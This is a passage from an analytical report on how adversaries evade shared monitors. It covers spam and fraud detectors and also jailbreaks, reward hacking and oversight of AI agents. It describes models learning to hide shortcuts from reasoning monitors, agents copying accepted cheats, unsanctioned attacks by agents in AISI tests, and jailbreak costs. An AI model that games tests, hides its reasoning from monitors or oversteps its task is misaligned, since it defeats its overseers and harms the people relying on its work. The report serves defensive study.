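Legitimate traffic can also contain many nearly identical images, such as those from a surveillance camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, first group similar images using a comparison with a secret random element, then check whether the classifier's scores for each group are related over time. Scores from an attacker's search tend to be related because each probe depends on earlier answers, whereas scores for separate camera pictures should not be.

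Lee and colleagues tested sequences of 50 images. Blacklight's default version flagged all 100 attack sequences but also 96 to 100 of the 100 camera sequences, depending on the classifier. The new detector flagged all the attacks and none of the camera sequences. Feng and colleagues' method also failed to get past its first stage against the new detector within 50,000 probes. However, Lee and colleagues' version of that method may have been weaker than the original, because it also failed against Blacklight on small photographs, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%.

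With language models, an adversary can extract knowledge by asking thousands of ordinary-looking questions. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, therefore judge questions in batches of 1,500. They convert each question into numbers that represent its meaning and compare the batch with a sample of past honest questions:

difference = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the sample) − 2 × (average similarity between batch and sample)

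If both contain the same mix of questions, the difference is close to zero. The detector flags a batch if its difference is larger than 95% of the differences between honest samples.

| Share of questions from the adversary | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

A million honest questions make about 667 batches of 1,500, so the defender would have to investigate about two false alarms. An alarm does not show which questions in the batch are suspicious. PRADA, an older detector designed for images, did much worse on text. In its original form, it flagged 51.6% of honest users' streams and only 49.0% of attackers'.

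An adversary can choose questions that look more like honest traffic. In one test, this lowered the detection rate at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the copy's agreement with the original from 78% to 70%. These tests all concern extraction, and the detector might do better or worse against someone searching for a single evasion.

### Probes spread over many institutions

A detector can only compare inputs in the same store. Chen and colleagues' detector needs 50 similar stored images before it can flag anything, and the shorter of their two attacks took 14,720 probes on average. If an adversary divided those probes evenly among 301 institutions with separate stores, each would receive fewer than 50 and none would detect the search. Blacklight is harder to evade this way because two similar inputs can trigger an alarm, but that also makes it more likely to flag honest users'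 inputs, such as camera pictures.

The distillation campaigns against Claude show the advantage of seeing all the traffic. The accounts in Anthropic's first report averaged about 670 exchanges each, too few to fill one of Liu and colleagues' batches. According to The Hacker News (2026), resellers spread the traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic could still see that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, because all the accounts were on its own service. A hundred institutions running separate copies of a monitor would have to combine their logs to see the same pattern.

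Combining logs helps detect an evenly spread search by providing more inputs to compare, although the probes' share of the traffic stays the same. If 200 of the 4,000 inputs at each of a hundred institutions are probes, they make up 5% of each log and 5% of the combined 400,000 inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a 5% share, the detection rate rose from 1.2% with batches of 100 to 74.4% with batches of 1,500. If the adversary probes only one institution, however, those 200 probes make up 0.05% of the combined traffic and become harder to find, so institutions should also keep checking their own logs.

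The combined logs also need a reference sample that is free of probes. When 1% of Liu and colleagues' reference sample came from the adversary, the detection rate at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% of the sample came from the adversary, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches. An adversary who was already probing before the institutions built their common sample could therefore contaminate it for all of them.

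Storage is a smaller problem. Li and colleagues estimate that a million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, so a hundred institutions with a million inputs a day each would produce 200 gigabytes daily. But a false alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 false alarms a day, and the number could be higher because companies often receive the same newsletter or invoice template. Fingerprints hide the content of messages, but anyone who can compute them could check whether another institution had received a particular message.

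### Limits and charges

An institution can also limit the number of probes per account or charge for each probe. But a charge high enough to deter adversaries would usually deter honest users too. If an evasion earns 50,000 and the search takes 20,000 probes, the charge would have to be at least 2.50 per probe to remove the profit, and few people would pay that to send an email.

Per-account limits work better when it is harder to get another account. Koskinas writes that South Korea requires a national identity number for gaming, so a banned cheater has to buy a new identity. Riot finds this remarkably effective at keeping cheaters out for longer. The same requirement would exclude honest people who lack the right documents, and it gives criminals a reason to steal identities.

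### The race between search and repair

Repair limits how long an evasion remains useful. Suppose a hundred institutions share a monitor and an evasion earns the adversary 100 a day at each of them, or 10,000 a day in total. If the search costs 50,000, as in the earlier example, the adversary breaks even after 5 days. If the vendor repairs the monitor after 3 days, the adversary has earned 30,000 and loses 20,000 overall. If the repair takes 20 days, the adversary profits by 150,000.

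The adversary can start a new search after each repair. If every search takes 10 days, the monitor has a known hole 23% of the time when repairs take 3 days and 67% of the time when they take 20. A repair that removes the underlying weakness also makes the next search longer, but one that only recognises the latest evasion may leave similar evasions easy to find.

A pause in updates at Riot shows how much regular repair can matter. The company releases no updates during its winter holiday, and Koskinas reports that cheating in Valorant rose during one such break. In Brazil, the share of ranked games with a cheater briefly reached 10%. After updates resumed, the worldwide share fell below 1%. The increases coincided almost exactly with the break, but Riot also had fewer staff at work, so the pause in updates may not explain the whole change.

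### Pooled reports and common patches

A vendor usually needs several reports before it can recognise an evasion, and a large group of customers supplies them faster. Let *g* be the adversary's daily gain at each institution and *r* the number of useful reports each institution makes per day. The vendor needs *K* reports to recognise the problem and *P* more days to repair it everywhere. With *n* institutions, the repair comes after *K*/(*nr*) + *P* days, and by then the adversary has earned:

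*ng* × (*K*/(*nr*) + *P*) = *gK*/*r* + *ngP*

The first part does not depend on *n*, because more institutions mean more victims each day, but their reports shorten the wait in the same proportion. Sharing increases the adversary's earnings only during the *P* days of the repair.

Suppose the daily gain is still 100 per institution, each institution makes one useful report every ten days, the vendor needs 20 reports, and the repair takes one day.

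| Arrangement | Days until repair | Adversary earns | After a search costing 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One institution with its own monitor | 201 | 20,100 | −29,900 |
| 100 sharing a monitor and their reports | 3 | 30,000 | −20,000 |
| 100 sharing a monitor but not their reports | 201 | 2,010,000 | 1,960,000 |

Sharing a monitor is nearly as safe here as having separate ones if the institutions also share their reports, but far more dangerous if they don't. Larger groups also need faster repairs. With 1,000 institutions, the adversary would profit by 70,000 if the repair took a day, but lose 5,000 if it took six hours. Vendors can distribute a repair quickly once they know of a flaw, as with Proofpoint's five-minute updates and Cylance's patch within days.

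Riot's games offer some evidence that a common system helps. Riot replaced League of Legends' separate anti-cheat system with Vanguard, which already protected Valorant. The average number of games a cheater played before a ban then fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10. Koskinas says this is partly because anti-cheat updates no longer had to wait for the game's own schedule. But Vanguard also has deeper access to players' computers than the old system had, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from sharing.

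Rspamd's public store of spam fingerprints and Visa's fraud score for enumeration attacks also use pooled data, but Visa's figures don't separate the effect of pooling from other changes. Pooling samples doesn't guarantee a repair, since many antivirus products in Haq and colleagues' study still missed recent files after a month.

Fast repair also changes how adversaries behave. Koskinas describes cheaters who expect a ban within a few games and so cheat as blatantly as they can until then. A fraudster who expects a repair within three days could likewise attack all hundred institutions in the first hour, before any reports arrive. The formula assumes a steady daily gain, so it would understate the losses from such an attack.

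Patching everywhere at once also spreads the vendor's mistakes. Koskinas discusses a faulty update to other software that left computers around the world restarting endlessly. To reduce this risk, Riot keeps the most sensitive part of Vanguard fixed and sends changeable settings only while someone is playing, so it can withdraw a bad setting by no longer sending it. A vendor serving a hundred institutions could first try each new rule at five of them for a day. In the example above, the adversary would earn 9,500 more from the other 95 during the trial, but a bad rule would flag honest customers at only five institutions.

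## What the evidence implies for monitors of AI systems

AI developers monitor what people ask their models and what AI agents do with tools such as a web browser. People who want forbidden answers behave a lot like spammers and fraudsters, so much of the evidence from spam, malware and fraud applies to them. That evidence applies less well to agents, which can get past a monitor without anyone intending it.

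### Five points of comparison

| | Spam, malware and fraud | People misusing an AI model | A monitored AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the adversary is | Mostly criminals seeking a profit | Anyone from a curious user to a state | The agent, which may have no aim of evading anything |
| Number of attempts | Limited by accounts, cards or testing fees | Limited by accounts and usage fees | Few per session, but many across copies and during training |
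| Feedback | Anything from a full score to silence | An answer or a refusal, usually at once | Whether the action went through, and rewards during training |
| Surrogate | The product itself, or a copy built by probing | Models with public weights, or copies built by probing | Possibly the agent itself |
| Cost of one miss | Usually limited and often recoverable | From nothing to mass casualties | From a spoiled task to harm to outsiders |

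An AI agent can overstep its task without a criminal directing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to complete simulated cybersecurity evaluations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out attacks nobody had authorised, more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had switched off the monitors that normally block such activity, so the result doesn't show whether they would have stopped these attacks.

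Agents that take enough actions can hit on a monitor's weakness by chance, even if none of them is searching for one. Suppose a thousand institutions each run a copy of the same agent, and each copy takes 500 actions a day. If one action in 10,000 oversteps the task, the copies overstep 50 times a day. A shared monitor that misses 5% of these actions lets two or three through daily. If the misses are all of one type, that type of action gets through at every institution.

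Human users may have surrogates of the monitors they face, which are models that imitate them. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) used the answers of commercial AI guardrails, which enforce a developer's rules, to build close surrogates of them. Anyone can also download a model whose weights are public and study it in private, as Skylight did with Cylance's antivirus software.

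Missing the misuse of an AI model can do more harm than missing a spam message, especially when the model is very capable. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI disabled the models' safeguards and had them attack a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. Both models found a way in. In public use, monitors help keep criminals from using that ability.

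Agents have already harmed people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests and added tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring before resuming them.

### The effort of defeating deployed safeguards

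A jailbreak is an evasion that makes a model give answers its developer forbids. A universal jailbreak works for many forbidden requests, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it, much as a spammer can reuse one evasion of a shared spam filter. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These systems combined several safeguards, including separate monitors and training to refuse harmful requests, so the results don't measure the monitors alone.

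Some AI systems have become much harder to defeat. AISI tried to obtain help with biological misuse from two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system and more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, to defeat the later one.

Part of that difference arises because the experts found and applied an already public weakness in the earlier system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the later one. The 10 minutes leave out the work of whoever discovered the public weakness. The comparison shows that the later system's developer had fixed the publicly known weaknesses, but it overstates how much harder original discovery had become.

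Progress was also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's work, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with public weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. AISI found that a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. Resistance seemed to depend mostly on how much effort the developer put into defences, so institutions can't assume that a more capable model comes with a better monitor.

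*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports a July 2026 test that estimated the cost of jailbreaking four models under the same conditions, using requests for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated cost of $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, and Grok failed in its weakest area for $24.

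The two stronger models withstood attacks costing up to $14,000, so defeating them could cost slightly more or far more. A cost of $14,000 would deter a seller of jailbreaks who earned $100 from each of 50 customers, but not one with 200 customers. It might not deter a person planning a single attack, who could consider it a minor expense.

Such a person can also choose the least defended model, as a money launderer can choose the bank with the weakest controls. If all four models could give equally useful help, the strong safeguards on two of them would not protect anyone from this adversary, who could pay $24 or $300 to get that help from one of the others. The safeguards protect more if only the well-defended models are capable enough to help. AISI similarly argues that strong defences on the most capable models can give society time to prepare before cheaper models gain the same abilities.

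OpenAI's figures on leaks of hidden reasoning also suggest that safeguards can improve quickly, but those tests were about copying reasoning, not requests for dangerous help.

### Training that rewards passing a monitor

A person has to probe a monitor deliberately to learn what it accepts, but an AI model can learn this during training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's many attempts at a task. If the score depends on a monitor's verdict, each attempt acts as a probe, and failed attempts don't get an account closed as a person's might.

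Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 if its code passes the tests and the monitor doesn't flag it, and 0 otherwise. Honest work passes the tests 40% of the time, while a forbidden shortcut always passes. The monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses in its written reasoning, but only 20% of those it doesn't mention.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 |
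| Shortcut, discussed openly | 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.8 |

Training would discourage open shortcuts and favour unmentioned ones. If the monitor caught 70% of the unmentioned shortcuts instead, they would earn only 0.3 and honest work would do best. Honest work earns more than unmentioned shortcuts if the monitor catches a larger share of those shortcuts than the share of honest attempts that fail. For a task that honest work solves 5% of the time, the monitor would have to catch more than 95% of them. Training therefore favours concealment most on the hardest tasks.

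Google observed something similar, described in a passage of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

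These percentages measure different things, but together they show how misleading the written reasoning had become. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, with about 11 unmentioned and 89 discussed. If the total grew by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, there were 126 at the end, with about 46 unmentioned and 80 discussed. Someone who counted only the discussed shortcuts would see a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen by about a quarter and the unmentioned ones had quadrupled.

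Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The evidence comes from only two runs, with a model that was small or briefly trained compared with those companies release, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarises earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues in which developers added a monitor of written reasoning to the training reward. Under strong training pressure, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent. Vaid also cites a study that found concealment can arise even when the penalty covers only a model's final actions. Not showing the reasoning to the grader therefore reduces the pressure to conceal but may not remove it.

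If an agent learns to evade a monitor during training, every copy of the agent starts with that ability. A hundred institutions that install both the agent and that monitor would therefore have the same gap from the first day. Their logs would not show the agent's earlier failed attempts, because those happened at the developer.

### Agents built from the same model as their monitor

An agent may also get past its monitor without deceiving anyone or learning anything about the monitor, because the two have a common origin. Suppose a coding agent misreads an instruction and concludes that it may delete another team's files. A monitor built from the same base model might misread the instruction in the same way and approve the deletion.

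The experiments on correlated errors support the premise, since they found that language models share far more mistakes than expected by chance and favour models that make similar mistakes. However, the experiments mostly used exam questions, and none measured how often a monitor approves a forbidden action because it shares the agent's misunderstanding. The size of the effect for agents can therefore only be inferred by analogy.

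One argument for using the same model anyway is AISI's warning that a capable model can be easier to attack if a weaker monitor can't follow what it is doing. A small monitor from an unrelated family may share fewer of a large agent's mistakes but understand less of its work. Before choosing, an institution would have to compare the misses caused by shared mistakes with those caused by poor understanding on its own tasks.

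### Public descriptions in training data

A model's training data can include research papers about monitors, product manuals and accounts of past failures. From such text, the model may learn that a certain monitoring product checks code for particular signs. It might then avoid those signs in its work, with or without a plan to evade the product.

A model probably learns general knowledge about a monitor from training data more often than it learns the exact boundary. In Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, someone with no feedback could use public text to guess which words would help spam get through, but needed several times as many words as someone who tested them. Similarly, a description in training data gives a model a starting point, but the model would still need luck or feedback to find a gap that the description doesn't mention.

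Vaid's experiments include the closest available evidence, although the information was in the agents' instructions rather than their training data. The agents had to write code, and one of the tests was faulty, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Of the 68 agents told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 broke this rule, compared with 4 of the 68 who weren't told. The agents who were told worked alone and the others worked in teams, but this difference is unlikely to explain the result, because only 7% of agents working alone broke the rule in a separate experiment.

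The sentence may have worked more as permission than as information. When agents had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, they often gave that acceptance as their reason for cheating. If permission is what matters, a neutral description of a monitor in an old research paper would have much less effect than an instruction at the start of a task. This route remains the least certain of the three because none of these experiments adds a description of a monitor to training data and measures what changes.

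### Cheating that spreads between agents

The same experiments show how agents can pass on a way to get around a check. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six advanced models. In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether the automated tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

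The agents' weights never changed, so the behaviour spread entirely through what they read. One agent's success became feedback for the rest, so they didn't need to probe repeatedly. The behaviour also varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for one OpenAI model and from 17% to 58% for another, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

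Catching cheats did not reliably stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected. A reviewer that good would also stop nearly all the copied cheats, so the immediate harm would be small. But every copied attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake, and a rejected example still shows agents a method that passes the tests.

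Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, with no labels. One agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. When honest agents warned about the faulty test, this held the share of agents cheating to 12% after three rounds.

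These rates may not apply to ordinary workplaces. Every task had a faulty test that honest code could not pass, which gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The habit also had limits, since none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on a second problem. In a different experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

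These results suggest that agents at institutions with separate monitors could still learn the same evasion if they read a common code library or message board. Spam filters don't have this kind of sharing. Whether cheats spread that way between companies is untested.

### Randomising

The case for randomising an AI monitor rests almost entirely on analogy. The main problem with randomising against people is that, like spammers, they can resend a failed request until the random draw is favourable if each attempt costs only a few cents. Randomising could help where failed requests have more serious consequences for users, for example where a developer closes accounts and requires proof of identity to open new ones.

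Randomising the choice of monitor during training could even make matters worse. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose monitor A or monitor B for each attempt. A shortcut that gets past only A earns an average reward of 0.5, and one that gets past both earns 1, so training favours the second. If the developer trained with A alone, the two shortcuts would earn the same reward, and B might still catch many of the learned shortcuts after release. Keeping a monitor out of training therefore looks more useful than adding it to a random mixture.

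An institution could have people review a random sample of a deployed agent's actions. Checking 5% of actions would probably reveal an agent that oversteps its task every day, but would stop a single irreversible action only 5% of the time. Institutions should therefore check every severe action and use random reviews only for minor ones. Random reviews also may not deter agents, because an agent that has misread its task doesn't weigh the risk of getting caught.

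### Varying the monitors

Direct evidence from AI monitors supports the argument, drawn from malware, for using monitors that examine different evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested monitors on payment approval and found that those reading the same evidence tended to be fooled together.

The evidence for varying only the underlying model is weaker. There is direct evidence that different language models make some of the same mistakes, but it comes from tasks other than monitoring. At the least, a monitor should not share a base model with the agent it monitors unless someone has tested how often the two fail together.

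Variety between developers doesn't protect society against a person who needs only one forbidden answer. The results of FAR.AI's leaderboard show how much safeguards can differ, but not how often people switch to the weakest model. A common minimum standard would help more than further variety, provided that developers don't all meet it with the same monitor. FAR.AI published such a standard alongside its leaderboard, based on defences that other developers already use.

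### Withholding feedback

Of the four defences, withholding feedback has the most direct support for AI systems, specifically during training. Google's two training runs are a good reason for developers not to reward or penalise what a model writes in its reasoning if they want that reasoning to remain useful to a monitor.

The drawback is that the developer gives up one way to train bad behaviour out of the model. Sometimes the developer can repair the task instead. When Vaid added a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for one model, from 61% to 32% for another, and only from 95% to 81% for a third.

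Vaid's experiments also directly support keeping cheats out of records that other agents read. Labeling a cheat as rejected reduces copying, but leaving it out would remove the example altogether. Investigators could still use a separate log. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the tests had accepted a cheat. Once the tests had accepted one, 82% of agents still cheated despite one warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

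Feedback is harder to withhold from agents at work, because an agent whose command doesn't run will notice and may try another way. Stopping the session at the first serious refusal prevents further attempts, but it also interrupts honest agents that made a mistake. This reasoning comes from the arithmetic of repeated probes, not from tests on agents.

With human users, a monitor can't delay a refusal the way Riot delays bans, because the user would receive the harmful answer in the meantime. The developer can still hide scores and reasons, and wait before closing accounts. Evidence from spam and malware shows that this slows adversaries down, but surrogate models built from guardrails' answers show that ordinary replies still reveal a good deal about what a monitor blocks.

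### Repairing quickly

There is direct but incomplete evidence that repair helps against human users. AISI attributes the progress in some systems partly to developers finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. The same developers also added monitors and improved their models' training, so the effect of repair alone is unknown. Repair helps little once a model's weights are public, because the developer can't change copies on other people's computers, and the people running those copies can switch the monitors off.

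The case for quickly repairing shared monitors of AI agents rests mainly on analogy with shared antivirus software and fraud monitors. A vendor that fixes a shared monitor protects every institution at once, but only from later actions. This helps less when one action can cause serious harm. After its own incident, AISI limited further harm by pausing its riskiest tests until it had made changes. An institution that depends on an agent for daily work may find such a pause much more disruptive.

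A developer can update the monitor to recognise a newly discovered shortcut without changing the agent. Training the agent to avoid the monitor's flags may instead teach it to take the shortcut less visibly, as the accident at Google suggests. The developer could reduce that risk by testing the retrained agent with a monitor that wasn't used in its training.

A problem also can't be fixed until somebody notices it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same environment. METR thought that OpenAI currently seemed to be detecting such behaviour, but warned that future models might hide it better. Fraud victims often report missing money, but when code passes its tests for the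 wrong reason, users may have no reason to complain until it fails.
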